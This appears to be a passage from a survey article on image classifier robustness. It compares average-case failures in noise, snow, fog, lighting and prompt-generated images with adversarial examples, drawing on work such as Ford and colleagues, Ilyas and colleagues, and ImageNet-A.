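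Confounding shifts are possible even with this much control. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate the setup with printed pictures. A method that chooses camera settings to suit the classifier did better than the camera's automatic exposure on the images released in 2025, but not in the recreated setup. The two setups used different cameras and lenses, and the released images appear to have lost more quality in printing and rephotographing. The method's advantage may therefore have depended on how the researchers printed and photographed the pictures.

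## Errors in random noise and the nearest adversarial example

Ford and colleagues make the strongest argument that average-case and worst-case failures are one phenomenon. It concerns Gaussian pixel noise, which adds to every pixel value a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They argue that if a classifier makes even a few errors in such noise, there must usually be an error very close to the original picture, where an attacker can find it. The argument rests partly on a theorem and partly on measurement, and some of its steps don't carry over to snow, night or painting styles.

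### The error set

The error set E contains every possible picture that the classifier gets wrong. Each picture is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so their space has 3,072 dimensions. Adding random noise to a clean picture produces points scattered around it, and the error rate μ is the share of those points that are in E. An attacker cares only about d, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest point of E, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Ford and colleagues assume that neither the noise nor the attack changes the correct label.

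In general, μ and d need not be related. If a tiny part of E lay right beside the picture, an attacker could find it, but random noise would almost never land in it. So the argument depends on an assumption about the shape of E.

### A flat boundary

Suppose that E is everything beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the clean picture, as it is for a linear classifier with two classes. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it is itself normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The noisy picture is an error when this part exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, then

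μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

In Ford and colleagues' example, the error rate is 1% and σ is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixel values, n, but the noise typically moves a picture by σ√n. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, so a typical noisy picture is about 24 times as far away as the nearest error. With only three dimensions, a typical noisy point would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

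If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise changes a typical value by about 25 of the usual 255 steps. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly, alters each value by about one step. The attacker needs so little because the entire change is directed at the boundary, while nearly all of the noise lies in other directions. Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had shown that for linear classifiers the gap between random and adversarial robustness grows with √n.

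### How closely real networks follow the formula

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still holds. For each test picture, they found the noise level σ at which the error rate reaches 1%, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ from the picture. Across three CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet networks, the medians for groups of 50 pictures mostly lay close to the predicted line. The largest departure was for an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted. An attack can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than measured.

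One example is an ImageNet photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From this rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at a chosen wrong class found one at 0.189. The prediction was good, given that typical noisy copies were 31.4 away. However, an attack that allowed any wrong class found the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at distance 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. This doesn't refute the formula, since the prediction used only the poodle errors. But if the indri boundary were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri", and the example doesn't give the actual percentage.

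The prediction is less accurate for the paper's CIFAR-10 example. At σ = 0.04, the network classified 0.21% of the noisy copies as "frog", and the attack found an error at a distance of 0.159. The paper gives the predicted distance as 0.081, although its formula gives 0.114.

Ford and colleagues also drew flat slices through the space of pictures, each passing through a clean picture, an error from random noise and an error from an attack. In several slices, both errors lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. In others, the classifier assigns the two errors to different classes.

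### A bound for error sets of any shape

A theorem from the 1970s, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, removes the need for a flat boundary. Take any error set E that contains a share μ of the noisy pictures, and enlarge it to include every point within a distance ε of it. The enlarged set contains at least this share of the noisy pictures:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

Sets with a flat boundary grow the most slowly, and the formula is exact for them. Since Φ(0) is one half, the share reaches one half when ε = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. So for any classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy pictures are within 0.23 of an error.

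Ford and colleagues compared this limit with real networks by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the limit, so a network could move its errors much farther from the noisy pictures only by making fewer of them. Even with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to fall below one in 10¹⁵ before the typical nearest error was more than 5 away. A change of length 5 can be almost invisible in an ImageNet photograph.

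The theorem is about noisy pictures, though, and an attacker normally starts from a clean one. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a CIFAR-10 classifier errs only on pictures more than 5.71 away from the clean picture. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy pictures are that far out, and half of all noisy pictures are within 0.17 of an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean picture has no error within 5.71. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that clean pictures have errors nearby, and the evidence for that claim comes from the measurements.

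At least one real network does not follow this pattern. An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small changes to every pixel, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. The adversarially trained classifier seems to have learned to convert grey values to black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

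### Why snow, night and paint are different

Gaussian noise scatters pictures evenly around the clean one. Darkness, by contrast, moves every picture in roughly the same direction, and so do fog and some painting styles. In the flat-boundary model, suppose that a change first moves the picture a distance a towards the boundary and then adds noise. The formula becomes

d = a − σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With a = 5, σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at 5.23, not 0.23. A classifier could therefore fail often at night even if every error were far from the daytime photograph. (This is a simple extension of the formula, not a result from Ford and colleagues.)

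Their own results on simulated weather also suggest that fog is different. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was far more accurate than the ordinary one in shot noise, the grain seen in dim photographs, at 82.8% against 59.3%. In snow the two were about equal, at 82.6% and 83.3%. In fog the adversarially trained network was much worse, at 72.7% against 90.4%, even though its nearest errors were farther away.

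The formula is also hard to apply because μ is the error rate for one picture over many random changes. Tests with generated snow mostly gave each picture a single snowfall, so they don't show whether the errors are spread over all the pictures or confined to a few that fail in every snowfall. Errors in random snow would have to be spread over all the pictures to suggest that an attacker could fool the classifier on nearly every one.

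### The number of adjustable settings

The attacker's advantage in pixel noise comes from having thousands of directions to choose from. A snow simulator may have only a few settings, such as density, flake size and wind. The following calculation is the author's own illustration of how much this matters, not a published result. Suppose that an edit has k adjustable numbers, that each varies independently with the same normal distribution, and that errors begin at a flat boundary in the space of settings. If 1% of random settings cause an error, then

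typical distance of a random setting ÷ distance of the nearest error = √k / 2.33.

For k = 3 the ratio is about 0.7, so the attacker needs a more extreme setting than a typical random one, and choosing it deliberately does little to make the change subtler. For k = 8,192 the ratio is about 39, so the attacker can succeed with a change about 1/39 the size of a typical random one.

These assumptions are strong. A small change in a setting may move a snowflake over a bird's eye, making a large visible difference, and the boundary may be jagged as a result. Some edits don't fit the model at all. In Stylized-ImageNet, for example, the setting is the choice of painting, and there is no obvious way to change it slightly.

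The closest published support comes from *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), in which Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved that if an attacker can use only m randomly chosen directions out of n, the nearest error is about √(n/m) times farther away than for an unrestricted attacker, provided the decision boundary is not too curved. With 1% of the directions, it is only ten times farther. They checked this on 1,000 pictures per network. For two ImageNet networks, the measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.04 times the predicted ones when the attacker could use between 1% and 100% of the directions.

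For three random directions in an ordinary ImageNet picture (224 by 224 pixels), the formula gives a factor of about 220, although it is much less precise for so few directions. Fawzi and colleagues also tried directions that weren't fully random, letting the attack add only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. The attack still made a network classify the picture as a pineapple, with a change nobody would notice. This is one example with faint lettering, so it is only weak evidence about visible snow.

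The starting noise of a diffusion editor is a more promising case, because it is usually Gaussian and contains thousands of numbers. The isoperimetric theorem then applies even if the boundary of the error region isn't flat. If 1% of starting noises yield a misclassified snowy picture, at least half of all starting noises are within a distance of 2.33 of one that does. The typical length of a starting noise is much larger, √k, or about 90 for k = 8,192. An attacker could therefore turn many harmless snowfalls into ones that cause errors by changing the starting noise very slightly. Whether the picture would also change only slightly depends on the generator. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) describes a 2018 bound on robustness for generated images that assumes small changes in the starting numbers have small effects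 on the picture. The bound also requires different classes to lie close together in the space of starting numbers.

Counting the settings can be misleading if some matter much more than others. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the theorem to Gaussian noise with different spreads in different directions. For ordinary distance, σ in the bound becomes the largest spread in any direction. If fog varies mainly in density, adding a thousand small variations hardly changes the ratio, so k is effectively close to 1.

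### Objections and later theory

Later theory focuses more on how poorly random tests detect vulnerability. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found small adversarial changes for 94.2% of the ImageNet pictures they tested on a ResNet-50. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these pictures, up to ten times as large as the adversarial one. The network misclassified only 2.5% of the pictures even once.

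This is compatible with the geometry of Ford and colleagues. In 150,528 dimensions, a flat boundary produces 1% errors only when the noise is about 167 times longer than the adversarial change, so noise ten times longer should almost never cause an error. The 2.5% of pictures that did fail are therefore surprising, and suggest that some boundaries are not flat. The result makes noise tests less useful in practice, because a classifier that passes thousands of them may still have an error very close to nearly every picture.

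Clean photographs, unlike Gaussian noise, aren't crowded together so tightly that any classifier with some ordinary test errors must be vulnerable. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. It found a possible error set that contained 14% of the pictures, and only 29% were either in the set or close enough to be moved into it. By comparison, an adversarially trained network with 13% ordinary errors failed on 53% under attack. Prescott and colleagues then found a set containing 5.2% of the pictures, with just 6.3% in it or close enough. Nobody knows whether training could produce a classifier with such an error set, and these results don't affect the bound for noisy pictures.

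Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found evidence that ordinary and adversarial errors are different in kind. In a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data, ordinary errors were mostly near the true border between classes, where people also have difficulty. Adversarial errors were almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only attacks that produced valid pictures for the task, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest looked like ordinary hard cases. If photographs behave the same way, an attacker restricted to fully realistic snow would find far fewer errors than one who can add any pattern. But the task was artificial, and nobody can define the set of realistic photographs as exactly as the set of valid pictures for this task.

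Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) deny a link most directly, in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They trained networks on five broad groups of ImageNet animals and divided accuracy under each change by accuracy on unchanged images. Adversarial training raised this score from 0.81 to 0.95 for Gaussian noise but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.75 for loss of contrast. The average over ten changes stayed at 0.85, and they concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. That seems too strong, since the average combines a large gain with several losses. Ford and colleagues would predict the gain for noise, and the loss for contrast resembles their result for fog.

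### Non-robust features

The flat-boundary argument uses the error rate in noise to predict how close the nearest error should be, but it doesn't explain why the boundary lies where it does. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a rival explanation of what causes adversarial examples. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label, that classifiers learn these patterns because training rewards only accuracy, and that attackers alter them.

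Their definition uses two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any number computed from a picture, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that the feature correlates with the correct label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes y · f(x) as small as the budget allows for each picture. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust.

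To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 training pictures very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned them to a wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Its accuracy was 63.3% when they had chosen the wrong classes at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

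A harder version of the experiment labeled every dog as a cat and gave every other class a fixed replacement label too. A network that learned from the visible objects would get nearly everything wrong on the real test, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The faint changes must have carried information that also helps identify real cats.

This is strong evidence that predictive patterns contribute to adversarial examples. It also helps explain why the same adversarial change often fools several separately trained networks, which the geometry doesn't explain. The networks presumably learn similar patterns. Both accounts can be true, since a boundary can be nearly flat and also depend on faint patterns, but they suggest different remedies. Ford and colleagues would reduce errors in noise, while Ilyas and colleagues would stop the network from relying on non-robust features.

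Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that these features cause every adversarial example, and they cite a construction of adversarial examples that have another cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way ordinary image features are. If they were, one would expect a network to learn good general representations from them alone.

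*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the patterns are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, snow could accidentally hide the same details that an attacker deliberately alters, and the two failures would share a weakness. There is less reason to expect this if the patterns are unrelated to anything visible.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Natural Jammers* that such patterns also cause ordinary errors. They looked for unaltered ImageNet photographs that an ordinary network gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right. These made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the validation set in their main comparison. Removing fine detail from the photographs corrected 31.8% of the ordinary ResNet-50's errors on them. They conclude that fine detail had misled the network.

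The figure probably overstates the effect. The ordinary network got all the selected pictures wrong, so any change could only raise its accuracy from zero, and cropping also corrected some errors. Fine detail isn't harmful by itself. Transplanting it to other photographs transferred the wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. A more direct test for weather would be to repeat the relabelling experiment with adversarial snow. If a network trained on snowy dogs relabelled as cats could recognise real cats, the snow would have to contain some of the faint patterns that networks use to recognise cats.

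## Searching for the worst snow, lighting, wording or photograph

If a classifier's errors occur throughout the range of possible snowfalls, an attacker should be able to find them by choosing the snowfall deliberately. Researchers have searched in this way through simulated snow and fog, camera and lamp settings, the wording of prompts, and collections of existing photographs. None of these attacks adds unrestricted pixel noise, but they differ considerably in how much freedom the attacker has and in how well researchers checked that the object was still recognisable.

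### Choosing the snowflakes

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the snow and fog of ImageNet-C so that an attacker could optimise them. The snow consists of small flakes at random places, and the attacker uses projected gradient descent to adjust their intensity and direction. The fog still comes from the diamond-square algorithm, but the attacker chooses parameters that are random in ImageNet-C.

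In their example pictures, random snow and fog barely affected the classifier, while the optimised versions caused confident errors. Optimisation made the flakes fainter, so light optimised snow did more harm than heavy random snow. A few examples can't show how common this is, but a much longer version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), gives rates. It has the same title, although it cites work from as late as 2023, and it expands the ImageNet-UA benchmark to nineteen attacks. The main score is the average accuracy under eight core attacks, which include snow but not fog. Other core attacks overlay wood grain or coloured polygons, or warp the picture. Developers may use the other eleven attacks to tune a defence, but may not use the core attacks when building it.

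For an attack A and a picture x, the attacker may produce any picture in the set

{A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

In this version of the snow attack, δ lists the intensities of the individual flakes, and ε limits the square root of the sum of their squares. The attacker can have a few bright flakes or many faint ones, but chance decides where they lie. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 test pictures:

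| Model | No snow | Random snow | Snow optimised against ResNet-50 | Snow optimised against the model itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-small | 78.5 | 78.6 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1 | 81.4 | 65.2 | 0.6 |

Random snow from this simulator barely increases the classifier's errors. It is evidently much milder than ImageNet-C's snow, which causes many errors without optimisation. The gap between random and optimised snow therefore depends on the simulator and the budget.

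Trying many random settings is much less effective than searching with gradients. Kaufmann and colleagues found that 1,000 random tries per picture left an average accuracy of 74.1% across the attacks, compared with 7.2% for the gradient method. The flat-boundary model predicts this gap for changes with many adjustable settings.

Paid raters checked the labels of pictures from 200 classes. For each picture, four raters either chose a name from a list or marked the picture as too corrupted. The majority answer was correct for 95.4% of unaltered photographs and 90.0% of those with optimised snow. Snow therefore made some objects harder for people to recognise, but this accounts for only about five percentage points of an accuracy loss of more than 70. There was no such check for fog.

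It is less clear whether the optimised snow affects classifiers the way ordinary snow does. The search tunes each flake's brightness to the classifier, so a scatter of faint flakes could act much like coarse pixel noise. But snow optimised against ResNet-50 also lowered ViT-small's accuracy by 23 points compared with random snow, whereas pixel noise optimised in the same way lowered it by only 5. This may be because the flakes cover details that both networks need. The snow also changes the picture more than the noise does, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

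### Does robustness to chosen snow track robustness to distribution shift?

Kaufmann and colleagues compared their attacks with only one test of distribution shift, ImageNet-C, using six versions of ResNet-50. Networks with less error on ImageNet-C were more accurate under random versions of the eight core attacks. The correlation between error and accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is −0.93. Under the optimised versions it is +0.82, so the networks that did worse on ImageNet-C tended to do better against the attacker. (The caption of the published table states the opposite, but the numbers agree with the paper's main text.)

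The positive correlation comes almost entirely from two adversarially trained networks. Among the other four, the ImageNet-C score improved from 76.7 to 61.1 (lower is better), but accuracy under attack stayed between 1.6% and 4.8%. So a large gain in average-case robustness to simulated damage brought very little worst-case robustness.

The paper makes no comparison with ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or real snow. Its closest evidence about natural shift comes from a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the combination that helped with the renditions in ImageNet-R. This model averaged 1.8% accuracy under the eight attacks, compared with 1.0% for ordinary training.

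Larger and more recent models do better. ConvNeXt-V2-large averages 19.2% accuracy over the eight attacks but reaches only 4.0% under snow. The largest DINOv2 model tested has the best average, 27.7%, and reaches 14.2% under snow. Its snow figure may be too high. DINOv2 also seemed to resist pixel noise, with 15.3% accuracy, until Kaufmann and colleagues used a stronger search and its accuracy fell to zero. The snow attack uses the same basic method as the weaker search, so a stronger search might find many more errors.

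### Moving the camera and the lamps

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, tested whether an attack can succeed by changing only the camera and lighting, which have far fewer settings than a snowfall has flakes. They rendered about half a million pictures from three-dimensional models of objects in 11 categories, all with the same plain material and background. Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it faces, three for which way is up, and one for the width of its view. Each scene has one to four lamps, and 11 numbers describe each lamp's position, direction, size and colour. The researchers drew the settings for training and test pictures at random from the same known ranges, so there was no distribution shift between the two sets.

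Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a picture that the network classifies correctly and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw several new sets of camera or lamp settings from a normal distribution centred on the current ones.
2. Render a picture for each set and classify it.
3. Stop if the network gets any of the pictures wrong.
4. Otherwise, shift and reshape the normal distribution towards the settings that brought the network closest to an error.

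The search stops after 15 rounds if it hasn't found an error. It uses the network's predictions and confidence but not its weights. Madan and colleagues chose this approach because gradient descent worked poorly for finding errors with so few settings.

The table shows each network's accuracy on random pictures, and the share of correctly classified pictures for which the search found an error, all in percent:

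| Network | Accuracy on random pictures | Error found by adjusting the camera | Error found by adjusting the lamps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 75 | 71 | 42 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76 | 58 | 36 |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 | 40 |
| ViT | 58 | 85 | 65 |
| DeiT | 63 | 85 | 51 |

The anti-aliased network is a convolutional network modified to be less sensitive to small sideways shifts. For the plain ResNet-18, successful searches changed the camera's position by an average of 1.8% of its range and the lighting by 6.5%. Each attack rate comes from ten batches of 20 pictures, so it could be off by about six percentage points by chance.

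Adjusting the camera made ResNet-18 misclassify 71% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, so its worst-case accuracy is at most 22% (29% of 75%). With the lamps, worst-case accuracy is at most 44%. The lamps have more settings than the camera, but adjusting them did less damage, so the number of settings is only a rough guide to what an attacker can achieve.

These results are less surprising given how weak the networks already were. ResNet-18 misclassified a quarter of random pictures, and its errors showed no clear pattern across camera positions, so a view it gets right will often have a failure nearby. The two transformers had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest attack rates. A network that rarely misclassifies random views might be much harder to attack, but this experiment didn't test one.

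The labels are correct because the search never changes the object and the permitted ranges keep it lit and in the frame. But Madan and colleagues didn't measure how well people recognise these objects from odd angles, without their usual surface and under coloured lamps, so some of the pictures may be hard for people too.

### Are these errors out of distribution?

The misclassified pictures that CMA-Search finds have settings from the same ranges as the training pictures, and each was about as likely to appear in training as the correctly classified picture next to it. So the common explanation for a classifier's failure, that the picture was "out of distribution" (unlike the training pictures), can't account for these results.

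A test set made up only of CMA-Search's results has a different distribution from the training set because of how its pictures were chosen, although any one of them could have come from the training set. "Out of distribution" is therefore clearest when it describes a collection of pictures or the process that produced it. It fits a single picture only if the process that generated the training set would almost never have produced anything similar. For example, a snowy street would qualify if the training set had no snow, but a picture with the camera position changed by 2% would not.

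This distinction is harder to apply to ImageNet, because nobody can write down the distribution of web photographs. Madan and colleagues also ran their search on ImageNet photographs, using a program that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different position. They found views that fooled a ResNet-18 and CLIP, but they give only examples, not rates. They left out pictures the program had blurred, and acknowledge that the rest may not belong to the original distribution.

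They also conclude more broadly that adversarial examples arise mainly because, in high-dimensional spaces, most pictures lie close to a true border between classes. A network that misplaces the border even slightly would then make errors near most pictures.

Their best evidence comes from artificial data. Each example was a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and all between 20 and 40 for the other. Networks classified more than 99% of new examples correctly, yet CMA-Search found an error near almost every one unless the training set was very large. Preventing this required about 100 times as many training examples for lists of 100 numbers as for lists of 20, and even ten million examples weren't enough for lists of 500. In plots of the space around individual examples, the errors formed one continuous region next to the border between the classes.

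The rendered objects support this theory much less clearly. Viewing an object from slightly further left doesn't bring it closer to being a different kind of object, and a network with 75% accuracy presumably makes many errors far from any true border. Madan and colleagues couldn't repeat their plots for the rendered pictures because the border between two kinds of object is hard to define.

### Choosing the words of a prompt

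An attacker has fewer choices when varying a prompt than when varying snowfall, but each choice can change the whole picture. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a sentence template about an animal, with slots for number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. The weather slot had eight options: sunny, rainy, cloudy, snowy, windy, foggy, stormy and humid. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, produced eight pictures from each completed prompt and filled in whatever the prompt left unspecified.

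They chose the words with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by recombining the better ones. For each animal it began with 20 random prompts and gave each prompt p the score

F(p) = ASR(p) + 0.1 · SEM(p).

ASR is the share of the prompt's pictures that the classifier gets wrong. SEM uses CLIP to estimate how well the pictures match a phrase like "a photo of a cat", and is meant to keep the animal recognisable. Prompts with higher scores are more likely to become parents. A new prompt takes each word from one of its two parents, and occasionally a word changes at random. In every generation, the method also removes two of the lowest-scoring prompt's words from the list of options. It stops after eight generations.

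Zhu and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 on generated pictures of ten animals. It misclassified 84.7% of the pictures from the optimised prompts, 36.5% of those from random words in the same template, and 4.1% of those from plain prompts such as "generate an image of dog". Most of the animals in the optimised pictures were strange in several ways at once. The error rate was just as high, at 85.7%, after they retrained the classifier to distinguish only the ten animals, so the errors can't be explained by the classifier reasonably naming another object in the picture, such as a cat's glasses, instead of the animal.

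They then counted words in the prompts behind 198 misclassified pictures, using only prompts that fooled the classifier more than 87.5% of the time. "Foggy" appeared for 46.3% of these pictures and "humid" for 35.5%. If the eight weather words had been used equally, each would have appeared for 12.5%. The other six, including "snowy", made up at most 18.2% combined. Other frequent choices were "green" (61.0%), "stretching" (53.3%), "two" (50.5%) and "wearing clothes" (38.1%).

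These frequencies don't measure how harmful each word is, because in a genetic algorithm a harmless word can spread by sharing a prompt with a harmful one. This method also deletes words from the worst prompt at random, so a harmful word can disappear for good. Fog plausibly makes animals harder to recognise, because it hides detail and lowers contrast. "Humid" describes something barely visible in a picture, so it may have spread alongside a harmful word.

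As a check, Zhu and colleagues wrote 12 new prompts that combined frequent words, for instance a dog wearing clothes on a foggy day. The classifier got 72.9% of the 48 resulting pictures wrong, compared with 29.3% for random words. The test confirms that the words cause errors in combination, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fog.

### From searched words to real photographs

The words also made a difference for photographs found online. Zhu and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "a horse in a foggy day" and "a cat is stretching", and the classifier misclassified 21 of 50 photographs (42.0%). It misclassified 7 of 50 (14.0%) found with random words. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference. But the 42% covers several conditions together, so it isn't an error rate for fog. Photographs found with different phrases may also differ in other ways, such as how much of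 the animal is visible.

This test connects the two kinds of failure more directly than most. A snow attack tunes the flakes to one picture and one classifier, and that exact pattern will almost never occur naturally. But a word like "foggy" describes many pictures, so a search over words finds a condition under which the classifier often fails. Photographs taken in that condition are an ordinary distribution shift, and the error rate on them is an average-case figure, even though an attacker chose the condition.

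The evidence that the generated pictures still show the right animal is weaker than the raters' check on the adversarial snow. Ten volunteers rated from 1 to 10 how clearly pictures showed the intended animal. The average was 8.1 when the algorithm used the CLIP score and 3.3 when it didn't, so without the score many of the apparent successes would have been pictures of something else. An average of 8.1 is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how many pictures failed to show the animal.

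The same uncertainty applies to the results on other classifiers. Pictures optimised against a ResNet fooled eleven other networks 86% to 92% of the time, a far higher rate than for the snow in the table. The networks may share a weakness in recognising foggy, green, stretching animals, or some of the pictures may be such poor depictions that no classifier could be expected to get them right. Prompts optimised with Midjourney also gave error rates of 63% with DALL·E 3 and 73% with Stable Diffusion, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to Midjourney.

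### Choosing existing photographs

The last of these searches selects photographs without altering them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built the test set ImageNet-A by downloading photographs and keeping only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The attacker chooses among the available photographs and has no original picture to stay close to, so a larger collection plays the same role as a larger perturbation budget.

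The photographs came from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, and covered 200 ImageNet classes chosen so that confusing any two would be a glaring mistake. Two slightly different ResNet-50s classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited each kind of mistake to 15 examples, so that one common confusion couldn't dominate the set. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the networks' test and 1,452 after the limit on repeated mistakes, and graduate students picked 80 of those.

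In the last step, the students checked the labels. They memorised the class names so that they could reject pictures that were unclear or wrongly labelled, or that showed more than one class. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the final 7,500 photographs correctly.

ResNet-50 was bound to score close to zero on this set, because the filter kept only images it had misclassified. The failure of other networks is more informative. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, gets around 2% right, compared with about 90% for ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. A newly trained ResNet-50 gets 2.2% and the larger ResNet-152 gets 6.1%. This is good evidence of a shared weakness, at least among convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

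After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described recurring causes of error. Networks relied too much on colour and texture, and they associated objects with their usual surroundings, such as shovels with snow. So real snow can mislead a classifier by suggesting the wrong object, even if it doesn't hide anything. But the set doesn't separate weather from other causes, so it gives no error rate for snow.

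Selecting photographs without altering them can also produce a collection very different from its source. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, ImageNet's validation and test sets are 0.99 apart, while ImageNet-A is about 50 from either. Part of that distance probably arises because ImageNet-A's photographs come from different websites, but how much is unknown without a comparison with unselected photographs from the same sites.

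### The bend at ResNet-50

On most natural shifts, accuracy on the shifted test rises steadily with ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet-A, however, Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the trend at ResNet-50, the model used to filter the dataset. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% for 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

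To see why, suppose, as a simplification, that all classifiers find the same photographs hard and that better classifiers get more of them right. If ResNet-50 gets 90% of photographs right, the filter keeps only the hardest 10%, and weaker classifiers get none of these right. A classifier with 91% ordinary accuracy gets a tenth of them right. Each further point of ordinary accuracy adds another 10 points on the filtered set, which is close to the slope that Taori and colleagues measured.

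The steep rise therefore comes mostly from the filter, and a big gain on ImageNet-A may not mean that a model has become unusually robust. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering for one model's errors does not necessarily produce a harder shift, since later models close the gap quickly. They mention a similarly built language test where the best score rose from 59% to 86% within two months of publication.

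Training methods that help with other shifts made little difference on ImageNet-A. Training on stylised pictures added 0.13 points to ResNet-50's 2.2% accuracy, and AugMix raised it to 3.8%. CutMix, which pastes a region of one training picture into another, did best of the tested methods, at 7.3%. But it also raised ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points, and above the bend even a small gain in ordinary accuracy comes with a large gain on ImageNet-A. Under the ImageNet-UA attacks, CutMix raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 1.6% to 6.1%.

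Even after Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, it classified less than 2% of the remaining photographs correctly. By contrast, when other researchers trained a classifier on the distortions in LAION-C, it gained about 30 points. Apparently, the photographs in ImageNet-A have little in common except that a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, so a network can't learn a general correction from about 6,000 of them. A larger network might have learned more.

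Better architectures and more data helped more. Training on ten times as many labelled pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.4%, while Res2Net, a redesigned 152-layer network, reached 22.4% and the transformer DeiT-base reached 28.2%. These scores date from 2021 or earlier. Given the slope above the bend, the much stronger models of 2026 very probably get most of ImageNet-A right, although the photographs have been public for years and some may have been in those models' training data. Finding the natural errors of a current model would require a new search, using that model as the filter.

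## Adversarial edits made from written instructions

An attacker can also fix the wording of an edit, such as "make it in snow", and search over the ways an image editor could carry it out, as Instruct2Attack does. Its ordinary and adversarial snow can be compared unusually directly because both come from the same editor, instruction and photographs. ResNet-50 is 71.6% accurate on the ordinary snowy versions and 2.0% on the adversarial ones. Most of the evidence suggests that the attack does more than expose a serious weakness to snow in the classifier.

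### Semantic attacks before written instructions

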